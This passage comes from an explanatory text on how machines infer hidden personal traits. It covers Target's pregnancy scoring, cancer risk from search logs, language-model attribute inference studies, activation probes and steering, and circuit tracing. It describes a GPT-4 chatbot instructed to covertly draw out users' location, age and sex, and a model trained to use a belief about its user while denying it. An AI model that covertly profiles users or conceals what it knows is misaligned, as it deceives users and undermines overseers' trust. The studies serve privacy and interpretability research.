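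At one setting, the model found 36 per cent of the cancers and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the other women. Among 1,000 women at such a clinic, 260 of them with cancer, it would flag about 94 correctly and 59 wrongly. A doctor could use this to decide whom to see first. Among a million people, 100 of them with cancer, the same rates would flag 36 correctly and about 80,000 wrongly.

### The teenager and the coupons

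Purchases leave a record much as searches do, and the best-known story about a machine detecting a hidden condition comes from retail. In *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, Duhigg (2012) reported that Target, an American retail chain, had built a model to identify pregnant customers. Its statistician Andrew Pole studied women who had disclosed their due dates through the company's baby-shower registry. He found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that he could use together to give every shopper a pregnancy score.

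According to Duhigg, a man walked into a Target near Minneapolis and complained that his daughter, who was still at school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned to apologise again, the father said his daughter was due in August.

There is good evidence that the model existed, since Pole had described the project at a conference in 2010. The story of the father comes from one unnamed employee, and nobody has shown that the girl received the coupons because of her score. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but declined to say which. The 87 per cent chance of pregnancy in his article was for a shopper an employee made up as an example.

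Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* quotes Eric Siegel, who ran the conference, as saying that Duhigg only implied a link between the girl's coupons and the model. The article also argues that the mailing should not have alarmed a father, because Target hid its baby offers among unrelated ones. This second argument is weaker, because Target started hiding the offers only after some women had reacted badly to them, and the girl's coupons may have come earlier.

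Even if the story is true in every detail, it would be weak evidence of the model's accuracy. If a shop sent baby coupons to 100,000 women chosen at random and 3 per cent were pregnant, it would reach 3,000 pregnant women, some of whom would not have told their fathers. The other 97,000 would throw the coupons away, and no journalist would hear about it. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, uses Target as an example of how ignoring false positives makes a prediction look uncannily accurate. Duhigg doesn't report how many women on Pole's list were pregnant or how many pregnant customers it left out, and we would need both numbers to judge the model.

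His article also makes a more troubling claim that doesn't depend on the story about the teenager. A Target executive told him that the company advertised lawn mowers next to nappies to make the baby offers look random, because women used the coupons as long as they didn't feel spied on. If so, Target acted on its inference and deliberately hid this from customers.

### Should a search company warn someone?

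A search company that suspects a user has cancer could tell them. In *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, Yom-Tov and Cherlow (2020) point out that such screening could reach people with poor access to doctors, but could also harm users' privacy, autonomy, health, and peace of mind.

With ten false alarms for every true one, warnings do more good than harm overall only if a correct warning helps more than ten times as much as a false one hurts. A false warning causes days or weeks of fear, and perhaps leads to scans. A correct warning is worth a great deal if it makes surgery possible, but even among patients who have potentially curative surgery, fewer than a quarter survive for five years. Paparrizos and colleagues cite an estimate that active screening for this cancer is worth its cost only if the chance of finding disease is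 at least about 16 per cent. The strictest threshold in the table meets that standard, at about 41 per cent, but the next strictest, at 9 per cent, does not.

Only a trial that counts deaths could show whether warnings help, because five-year survival rates can rise even if no one lives longer. A patient who dies at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find the cancer at 64, but not if they find it at 68. Gigerenzer raises this problem, called lead-time bias, as an objection to the researchers' suggestion that screening could increase five-year survival.

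A warning could also reach the wrong person, because Bing's identifiers were tied to a browser on one machine, which a whole family might share. And people who receive a false warning will probably start searching for pancreatic cancer, which could make the system more confident, just as Excel users who followed bad advice misled the experts in the Lumière study. Paparrizos and colleagues suggest gentler forms of warning, such as a summary of past symptom searches to take to a doctor.

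The company could instead make the inference and stay silent. This avoids frightening anyone, and silence is defensible when ten out of eleven suspicions are wrong. But the company would hold a list of people who may be seriously ill, which could leak or attract advertisers. Silence also becomes harder to justify as the probability of illness rises. If a warning would be right half the time, most people would expect a doctor with the same information to speak up.

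If a search company never computes the probability that a user is ill, it has no list of people who are probably ill and no warning to withhold from them. It also respects people who only wanted to look up a stomach ache. But the few people whom a warning would have helped won't get one, and they will never know that it could have helped. The company would also still have the stored searches, which Bing had already used to guess people's age and sex.

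The best case is for computing it only for people who ask. Paparrizos told Columbia that it might be feasible to work with a hospital whose patients agree to share their data, so that a doctor could weigh the result. Volunteers could also choose their own threshold in advance, as Lumière's users did. Many people would not take part. In the London study, 392 of the 652 eligible women agreed to, and many of those could not because of technical problems with exporting their histories. People with poor access to doctors might gain most from screening by search engine, but they would be especially hard to reach through a hospital.

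## Personal details inferred from ordinary writing

Attribute inference means using someone's text or other traces to deduce a personal characteristic they did not state. To train their program, the Bing researchers needed millions of search records and a way to find the people who had reported a diagnosis. Language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of it, make most of that work unnecessary. Someone can paste an online comment into a chatbot and ask where its writer lives.

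Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well language models do this. In their best-known example, a commuter complains about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. This is a right turn from the left-hand lane, and it is particularly common in Melbourne. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, named Melbourne from the comment alone. (The comment is invented. The researchers published only synthetic examples, modelled on real ones, to avoid exposing anyone.)

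A mention of hook turns works as evidence in the same way as the kettle at breakfast, but it is much stronger. Suppose that 1 in 200 people who post about commuting in English live in Melbourne, and that they mention hook turns 500 times as often as everyone else. One mention raises the odds that the writer lives in Melbourne from 1:199 to 500:199, a probability of 0.72. If the same person also uses an expression that is ten times as common there as elsewhere, and the two clues are independent, the probability rises to 0.96. A language model may never do this calculation explicitly, but what it has learned about who writes what serves as the behaviour model.

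### Five hundred Reddit users

Staab and colleagues took 520 random Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments posted between 2012 and early 2016 in forums likely to contain personal details. They gave each person's comments to nine language models and asked them to infer eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Each model could make three guesses per attribute.

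Reddit has no record of the true answers, so the researchers read the profiles and wrote down what they could infer, rating each answer for certainty and difficulty. They could see which forum a comment came from, which the models could not, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases. This took about 112 hours. They then dropped the answers they were unsure of, which left 1,066.

GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5 per cent of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses did so 95.2 per cent of the time (top-3 accuracy). Its first guesses were most accurate for sex, at 97.8 per cent, and least accurate for income, at 62.5 per cent. They were 86.2 per cent accurate for location, which GPT-4 had to name without a list of options.

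Eight attributes for each of 520 people made 4,160 facts to find, and the 85.5 per cent applies only to the quarter or so of which the researchers were reasonably certain. The researchers also inferred their answers from the same comments GPT-4 read, so the study, like the food-truck experiments, measures agreement with human observers. If a woman wrote mostly about cars, and both the researchers and GPT-4 took her for a man, the study would count GPT-4's answer as correct.

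The finding about speed and price is better supported. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models worked 240 times as fast as people, at a hundredth of the price, so 112 hours of human reading would take a model 28 minutes. A patient stranger could always have pieced together where a Reddit user lived, but it was rarely worth the effort.

### Chatbots that ask

A chatbot can prompt people to reveal useful details instead of waiting for them to come up. Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to be good company while secretly finding out where the user lived, their age and their sex. After each message, the chatbot privately summarised what it had inferred and used the summary to choose a harmless-seeming reply that might draw out more. These replies were probing actions, like the autonomous car's nudge.

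The researchers thought it would be unethical to try this on real people, so they had GPT-4 play the users as well. They gave it 20 invented profiles and told it not to reveal the private details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2 per cent of the time (67.9 per cent for sex, 60.3 for location and 49.6 for age). The experiment shows that such a chatbot was easy to build in 2023. It is poor evidence of how much real people would reveal, since they might get bored, lie or become suspicious of the chatbot's questions.

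### Histories without the self-descriptions

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) avoided the Reddit study's main weakness by having participants report their own age, gender and country. It covers 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories.

About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the whole collection contained personal information, but people rarely stated their identity outright. Most of the information concerned work, education, habits or mood. Only 1.5 per cent of that third were mainly about the person's age, and 0.3 per cent about their gender. Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, to remove messages in which people described their own age, gender, religion or background. They then asked the same model to guess each person's age bracket,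 gender and country from the remaining messages.

They report the results as weighted F1 scores, which are easiest to explain with the figures for gender. The model labelled 237 people as women, and 181 of them were. Its precision for women was therefore 181/237, or 0.76. But there were 360 women in the group, so its recall, the share of them that it found, was only 0.50. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

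The F1 score is 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men, which gives a weighted F1 of 0.76 when averaged by group size.

Whether 0.76 is good depends on what a program could score without reading anything. A program that always answers "male", which researchers call the majority-class baseline, is right 66 per cent of the time, since 697 of the 1,057 people were men. Its weighted F1 is only 0.52 because its F1 for women is zero, so the choice of measure greatly affects how impressive the model looks.

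| | Model's accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Model's weighted F1 | Baseline weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age (four brackets) | 52% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.23 |

An earlier version of the study reported much higher scores for gender (0.90) and age (0.84), and 0.88 for country. It had shown the model up to twenty growing portions of each history and stopped as soon as the answer was right, which inflated the scores by giving the model up to twenty chances to guess correctly. The revised scores are based on the model's answers after reading the whole history.

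The result for country may still overstate the model's ability. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software removed the names of places and organisations, but in their methods section they write that it only flagged them for a separate count. If a name such as "Lagos" stayed in the text, the model could sometimes have got the country directly from it.

### A single conversation

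Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found a much less alarming result in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They gave Kimi K2.6, a far newer model, single conversations from a collection of chats between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various language models, and had it pick an option for each of seven attributes. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each person gets exactly one label.

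| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the baseline, a program that always chose the most common answer, on only two of the seven. Kimi chose common answers such as "male" and "18–34" too often, but not consistently enough to match the baseline.

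The two studies' results are more similar than their headline figures. On gender, Llama's accuracy was 10 percentage points above its baseline and Kimi's was 9 points above its own. The raw scores are far apart because two thirds of the ChatGPT donors were men, while the other group was close to evenly split. Llama did best on country, which was not among Kimi's seven attributes. Country was also easier to infer from the donated histories, because many Brazilians write to ChatGPT in Portuguese, while the conversations Kimi analysed were all in English.

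The models did differ in how well they inferred age. Llama beat the baseline by 12 points and Kimi fell 2 points short of it, although they chose between different age brackets. The amount of text each model saw probably explains much of the gap. When Llama saw only the first 5 per cent of each history, it beat the baseline on age by 3 points. Weak clues need to accumulate, as in the Melbourne example, and one conversation may contain only one or two.

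The topic may also matter. In about three fifths of the conversations given to Kimi, the collection's creators had asked participants to discuss something controversial or related to their values. A person arguing with a chatbot about taxes for a study may reveal less about their age than one asking it for help with homework. Neplenbroek and colleagues also switched off Kimi's thinking mode to save computing costs, so the model could not reason at length before it answered. It's hard to say how much each of these differences contributed, because neither study tested its model on the other's conversations.

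For someone worried about their own privacy, a long message history is more relevant than a single conversation. A company that runs a chatbot has months of a person's messages, much more than a stranger would find in one leaked conversation.

### A good guess or a stereotype

Llama's mistakes on the donated histories were lopsided. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It named the wrong country for about 200 people, and for 113 of them it answered the United States or the United Kingdom, where none of the donors lived.

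Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the short explanations the model gave with its answers and found that the explanations repeatedly linked technical topics to men, technical skill to Westerners, fluent English to Americans, and contemporary interests to young people. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but the model's errors are consistent with these associations.

Any inference from text relies on generalisations about groups, including the inference that someone who writes in Portuguese is from Brazil. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who ask a chatbot about Linux are men and the other 30 are women. A program would then be correct to estimate a 0.70 probability that such a person is a man. But if it must choose one label and always chooses "male", it will mislabel all 30 women and none of the men.

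A stereotype starts from a wrong estimate of how strong the evidence is. English is an official language in both Nigeria and Pakistan, so fluent English should hardly count against either country. A model that treats it as a sign that the writer is American has a poor behaviour model, or a prior that fits the people who wrote its training text better than the people it is profiling. The instructions also contributed to the error, because they let Llama name any country. A profiler who knew that the donors came from four countries could have ruled out America.

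Another warning sign is that more evidence barely improved Llama's accuracy. It correctly identified 46 per cent of the women after a quarter of each history and 50 per cent after the whole history. It correctly identified none of the people over 45 at either point.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a system inferred a detail from someone's writing or applied a stereotype, because a stereotype is right about everyone who fits it. A system that associates Linux with men will label both a man and a woman who write about it as male. Zaman and Garimella point out that this harms them differently, since the man loses some privacy while the woman is recorded as a man.

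A system can also treat people differently without working out who they are. Neplenbroek and colleagues had three smaller models answer questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics after reading someone's earlier conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between social groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $340. Recommendations based on individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the advice, and they found it was only partly a stand-in for the person's social group.

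### Can people see it coming?

People could protect themselves if they knew which remarks were revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could tell. Each participant read four short synthetic comments and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes. Participants did not know that only one attribute could be inferred from each comment.

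On average, participants spotted the inferable attribute 48 per cent of the time. Random answers would have scored 40 per cent, because two of the five points on the scale counted as a yes. Participants did best on location, at 67 per cent, and worst on occupation, at 21 per cent. How often they used chatbots made no detectable difference.

Someone who answered "likely" to every question would have spotted every inferable attribute, so the researchers also calculated a score that gave half the marks for correctly ruling out the other seven attributes. Participants averaged 0.58, compared with the 0.50 they would have scored by answering "likely" to every question or "unlikely" to every question. By either measure, participants had a little insight into what a comment revealed, but not enough to rely on.

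The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment gave away and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. When a language model checked the rewrites, only 28 per cent had worked. ChatGPT, given a simple instruction to do the same, succeeded half the time.

In one comment, the writer joked that people had respected him more for driving them around since he turned 30, and the hidden attribute was that he drove a taxi. A participant changed this to say that people took him more seriously when he gave them rides, which left the clue in place. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing like this was the most common strategy and the least successful. Deleting the clue, replacing it with something more general or making it ambiguous all worked more often.

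The comments were invented, and the people judging them had not written them. People may be better at judging their own writing because they know what they have to hide, or worse because their own habits seem unremarkable to them.

### Why deleting names does not help

The hook-turn comment contains no name, address or date, so an anonymiser that looks for these would leave it unchanged. The clues in ordinary writing lie in vocabulary, subject matter and combinations of details, each of which may be harmless alone. Whether a phrase is a clue also depends on what the reader knows, so someone who has never heard of a hook turn would see nothing to delete.

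Staab and colleagues tried a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft on their Reddit comments. It replaced places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and words such as "husband" with asterisks. GPT-4 still gave the right location 55 per cent of the time, down from 86. The tool worked best on details that people had more or less stated. For the answers that the researchers had rated easiest to find, accuracy fell from 85 per cent to 44. In the middle of the difficulty scale it fell only from 78 to 64. (The drop was smaller still for the hardest answers, but those percentages correspond to only 13 answers, so the drop comes down to a single one.)

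Rescriber, a newer tool for cleaning up messages to chatbots, did no better in the survey by Wang and colleagues. It changed 78 per cent of the comments. In those comments, replacing details with placeholders blocked the inference 24 per cent of the time, and substituting more general terms blocked it 12 per cent of the time. In one comment, Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member". The model that checked the result still inferred that the writer was married, on the grounds that people with families often are. Rescriber's designers, however, built it to remove explicit identifiers, not to prevent inferences.

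Language models make better anonymisers because they can recognise indirect clues, but they miss some. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model checking the result still identified Munich. A participant did better by reducing the story to a local ghost and an executed man, which removed the clues to Munich but also much of what made the comment worth posting.

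Some newer designs use one model to search a text for personal details it can infer and another to rewrite the parts that reveal them. Such a system can only remove the clues that its first model detects. A comment that passes the check today stays online, and in five years a better model could find clues in it that the first one missed.

Companies could also train their models to refuse requests to infer personal details. In 2023 this offered little protection. Meta's models refused none of the requests about Reddit comments, Anthropic's refused 2.8 per cent and Google's refused 10.7 per cent. Many of Google's refusals seem to have been reactions to upsetting subjects in the comments, such as domestic violence, rather than to the invasion of privacy.

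### What an assistant's messages reveal about its user

People increasingly let software write for them, and what it writes may reveal personal details. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that answer routine messages using a stored memory of the user's life. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, but the colleague who arranges the trip can easily guess.

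The researchers created ten fictional users and gave each a memory of everyday facts. They added three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, a religion or financial trouble. The assistant had to reply to a message about travel, meals, lodging or a meeting. A second language model read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender. The researchers counted leaks only in tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records.

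The next table gives the results when the assistants had instructions not to overshare.

| Assistant | Named the attribute | Second model inferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The instruction helped. Without it, the second model inferred the attribute in 19 to 61 per cent of cases. But the assistants seem to have followed it mainly by not naming the attribute. They still asked for low-salt meals for a user with high blood pressure, or to be back before sundown on Friday for a Jewish user.

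Each figure covers five replies to the same message and counts a leak if any of them revealed the attribute, so a single email would leak less often. Huang and colleagues chose this stricter measure because nobody can take back a disclosure. To correct for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate at which the second model named the attribute when the memory held no sensitive records. They did not measure how often a recipient making such inferences would be wrong. Plenty of people order low-salt food without having high blood pressure, and a colleague who forgot this would be ignoring the base rate.

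Deleting names did little to prevent correct guesses here either. When the researchers removed the name of each condition from GPT-6.1-Sol's memory but left the surrounding details, the second model's first guess was right in 20.6 per cent of cases, compared with 21.0 per cent before. Letting the assistant reason for longer made no consistent difference.

Huang and colleagues suggest withholding sensitive memories from the assistant unless the task needs them, or having another model check each reply before it is sent. They did not test either idea. Sometimes a smaller change would be enough, such as having the assistant ask whether the room has a fridge without saying what the fridge is for.

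## Whether a chatbot holds a model of its user

A user model is something a chatbot stores or computes about a person and uses in its responses. If someone asks a chatbot what to wear to a birthday party and it suggests a dress, it may have a user model: it inferred that the user is probably a woman and chose the dress for that reason. Or it may have computed nothing about the user and suggested a dress because that is what people mention most when they write about parties. Zaman and Garimella told their language model to guess who had written the chat histories, so their results don't show whether a chatbot makes such inferences without being asked.

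Asking a chatbot about its user doesn't settle whether it holds a model of them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, to name the user's gender at the end of a conversation. It replied 88 per cent of the time that it could not make assumptions about gender. So they looked for the answer in the numbers the chatbot computes as it reads.

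### How an activation classifier works

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in one layer after another. In Llama-2-Chat-13B the list has 5,120 entries. An activation classifier, which the literature calls a linear probe, is a small program that tries to read one fact off this list. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

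P(user is a woman) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8. The total would be 1.6 and the probability 0.83.

To find the weights, researchers take activations from many conversations in which they know the answer and adjust them until the classifier's probabilities fit the known answers. They do not change the language model. Because the classifier can do little more than add, researchers often take a high score as a sign that the language model had already inferred the fact.

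Chen and colleagues could not find suitable conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900, each with an imaginary user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They told the models to make sure the conversation reflected the attribute. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text and agreed with the assigned label 88 per cent of the time for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education reliably. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because both the generated conversations and the classifiers trained on them confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

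The researchers trained two sets of classifiers on the model's activations. For the reading classifiers, they added the beginning of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activations at its last word. For the control classifiers, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. On conversations held back from training, the reading classifiers were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and the control classifiers 91 to 96 per cent.

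They also tested the gender classifiers on real people, using five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users who had displayed their gender on the site. The reading classifier had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for men and for women, of 0.85, and the control classifier had 0.70. A program that always answers "male" would score 0.50.

### Pushing the activations

Researchers can use the same weights to change what the model writes, which is called steering. In the small example, adding the three weights to the three activations raises the total from 1.6 to 3.49 and the probability from 0.83 to 0.97. If later layers of the model use what the classifier has found, the reply should change too.

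Chen and colleagues scaled up the control classifiers' weights and added them to the activations in ten of the model's layers while it generated its reply. For each attribute, they prepared 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two replies to each question with opposite settings, for example "female" and "male", and asked GPT-4 to match a reply to a setting. GPT-4 was right for every question on age and education, 97 per cent of those on socioeconomic status and 93 per cent of those on gender, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Steering with the reading classifiers' weights worked less well, at 80 to 93 per cent, although those classifiers predicted the attributes more accurately from the activations.

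Some of the changes were predictable. With the user's education set to limited, the model compared DNA to a special book of instructions for making a living thing. With socioeconomic status set to high, it greeted the user as "sir/madam" and recommended Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. The more strongly the researchers applied this setting, the more expensive its suggested cars and New York apartments became. Other changes were harder to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

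### Nineteen people and a dashboard

Chen and colleagues then built TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel beside it that shows the model's apparent estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each estimate starts as "unknown" and comes with a percentage. The user can pin an attribute to a value, and TalkTuner steers the model's activations toward that value and regenerates the answer.

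Nineteen people tried the system while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education averaged 78 per cent accuracy, and eight participants were surprised that such estimates existed or that they were so accurate. But every participant had at least a college degree, and 17 of the 19 were between 18 and 34. A program that always answered "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored about 86 per cent on this group, assuming that nobody was over 64. The comparison is rough because some conversations ended before the sixth turn, but the 78 per cent figure is not evidence that the chatbot is good at inferring these traits.

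Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women, though Chen and colleagues caution that the group was too small to establish a difference. When one woman told the chatbot that she owned no dresses, the panel showed her as a man with some schooling. The same happened to a woman who asked for camping ideas.

Changing the chatbot's estimates of users revealed more than seeing them did. When a man planning ten days in the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three participants got longer, more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman, who preferred the answers she got as a man, said it made her sad that the best settings "didn't actually match my profile". Five participants described the chatbot's inferences about them as uncomfortable and seven worried about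 privacy, but participants still rated their wish to see the panel in future at 6.11 out of 7 on average.

### A classifier that sees only the words

All of this assumes that the classifiers detect something the model inferred about the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, questions how much a high score proves. If the conversation already makes the answer plain, a classifier can do well on the model's activations simply because the activations preserve the words.

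Garg measured how much can be inferred about the user from the words alone. He trained a simple classifier, with no access to any language model, on counts of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters from the same role-played conversations. He calls the classifier's score the floor, and the difference between it and a perfect score the headroom.

| Attribute | Reading classifier | Control classifier | Wording alone | Wording alone, different author |
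|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | not tested |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Every reading classifier scores within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control classifier scores lower than the wording classifier. For gender, the reading classifier's two-point lead is about ten conversations out of 480.

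Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat (last column). Its accuracy dropped, so it had partly learnt how GPT-3.5 writes when given the role of, say, a woman. The user's side of the conversation was enough to nearly match the original scores, as one would expect, because the models that wrote the conversations had been told to make the attribute show.

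This test doesn't condemn every activation classifier. Earlier work had used Llama-2's activations to predict where named places lie on a map of the world. The spelling of the names explains 61 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, which is a lot, but the activations of the largest model explain 91 per cent. They recover 77 per cent of the headroom:

(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

Garg puts little weight on the same calculation for user attributes, because where the floor is 0.98, a difference of one conversation in a hundred is half the headroom. He concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the chatbot holds a model of its user. They don't show that it lacks one either, because when the words of a conversation reveal the user's age, a chatbot that had worked out the age would get the same score as one that had only kept the words.

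A better test would use clues that a language model can interpret but a wording classifier has had no chance to learn. For example, if none of the training conversations mentions a hook turn, the classifier cannot link the phrase to Melbourne, but the language model may have learned the link from other text. If the city could still be predicted from the model's activations, the model would have supplied information beyond the wording itself.

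The Reddit comments come closest to such a test. Real people wrote them, so GPT-3.5's mannerisms should be of little use there. The wording classifier would probably struggle, since it drops to 0.76 when only the author of the conversations changes. The reading classifier's 0.85 on Reddit is therefore the best accuracy evidence for a user model. However, Garg did not run his wording classifier on the Reddit comments, so the gap between the two classifiers there is a guess.

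The 0.85 also comes from activations taken just after the words "I think the gender of this user is", which prompt the model to work out a gender much as a direct question would. The control classifier, which reads the activations without that prompt, scored only 0.70. Chen and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because the training conversations contained no requests like the one they wrapped around the Reddit comments. They may be right, but then the modest 0.70 is the best figure available for what the model computes about real people unasked.

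### How far steering answers the challenge

Garg's comparison covers only what a classifier can read, and he says it doesn't test whether the model uses that information. Steering tests something similar. A wording classifier can't be used to steer the model, but steering with the control classifiers' weights changed the answers to nearly all of the questions in the intended direction. The model's later layers therefore respond to whatever the control classifiers picked out.

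It is less clear what the classifiers picked out. Conversations with imaginary rich users presumably mention yachts and private schools and include polite phrases. A classifier trained on them could find a direction in the activations that represents expensive things or a formal tone. Pushing the activations in that direction would make the model write "sir/madam" and mention a Mercedes, even without any estimate of who is asking. GPT-4's verdicts can't show whether the classifiers found a model of the user or only these associations, because GPT-4 was asked only which reply better suited a given kind of user.

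The answer that there are no direct flights to Hawaii fits a user model a little better. The phrase "no direct flights" isn't itself about money, yet it maksome sense as an answer fitted to a person with less of it. But cheap travel and connecting flights also go together in ordinary writing, so this evidence isn't decisive.

Steering also forces the activations to a value the researchers chose. It can show that changing the activations along this direction changes the answers, but not whether the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it. To show that Llama-2-Chat holds a user model in ordinary use, researchers would have to find that its activations shift along this direction when a user drops hints, and that blocking the shift stops its answers from adapting to those hints.

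The dashboard study has some informal evidence of this sort. A male participant who had said nothing about his gender kept getting suggestions for feminine clothes, though nobody was steering the chatbot, and the panel listed him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the estimate was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. A classifier that responded only to the user's words would be less likely to share the chatbot's mistakes. But the cases are anecdotes, and the classifier may have been responding to the talk of dresses, which the chatbot's own earlier replies had encouraged.

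The breakfast robot's estimate counted as an inference because it also changed what the robot did. Llama-2-Chat's activations carry information about the user, and altering them changes the reply. It is still unclear whether that information affects the reply when nobody alters the activations.

### From a hobby to a gender

Circuit tracing is a direct way to look for that connection. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the words a model is about to write and work backwards to the neurons (single numbers inside its layers) that contributed most to them. These neurons and the links between them form a small network called a circuit. To check the circuit, they replace every neuron outside it with its average value and see whether the model still behaves the same way.

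Their main example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later chatbot from Meta, they found 257 neurons that mattered for the answer, and picked out 23 that fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. The model had evidently used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

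Arora and colleagues apply the same method to user modelling and trace how the model infers a user's gender from stated hobbies. They look for neurons whose contribution to the output differs systematically between examples with different labels. This gives more detail than the dashboard because a circuit includes the intermediate steps, and researchers can suppress or amplify each one separately. If the model computes a gender from a hobby and then uses it, that gender would be a step between the input and the output, as Texas was.

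In all of their case studies, the researchers began the model's reply with "Answer:", so the circuit explains how the model reaches an answer that the prompt has called for. It doesn't show that the model computes a gender when someone who likes fishing asks for a soup recipe. The labels on neurons can also mislead, because they come from automatic descriptions. One neuron that helps to add numbers when the sum ends in 7 is described as relating to years and American presidents. In the Dallas circuit, steering the group labelled "state" did not change the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

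Even a perfect circuit would not show whether the inference is right, because a path from fishing to "male" would mislabel women just as the rule about Linux did.

### A chatbot trained to keep a secret

Llama-2-Chat's refusals also raise the possibility that a chatbot may use a fact about someone while denying that it has it. When Chen and colleagues asked for the user's gender in an ordinary message, they got the right answer only 10 per cent of the time, mostly because the model refused to answer. When they wrote the first words of the reply and let the model finish the sentence, it was right 86 per cent of the time. In one example, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

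This is not necessarily concealment. A guest who declines to guess the host's age may have no number in mind until somebody insists. To study concealment properly, researchers need a chatbot that is known to have the information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built one in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

Researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle. The answers always suited a user of one gender, such as a woman, but never mentioned the user's gender. Further examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers also mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, because training on so few examples can leave unnatural traces in the activations that would make the secret too easy to find.

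To check that the training had worked, the researchers gave the model questions with two possible answers. The right answer depended on the user's gender, and the question gave no clue to it. The original model did no better than chance, while the trained model did about as well as the original did when told the gender. But when asked in confidence for the user's gender, the trained model said it had no information.

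This chatbot learnt during training that its users are women, and it applies this to everyone, whatever they write. In Bayesian terms, it has a prior of nearly 1 that evidence does not change. The experiment is therefore about hiding a belief about the user, and the chatbot does not have to infer anything from the individual user.

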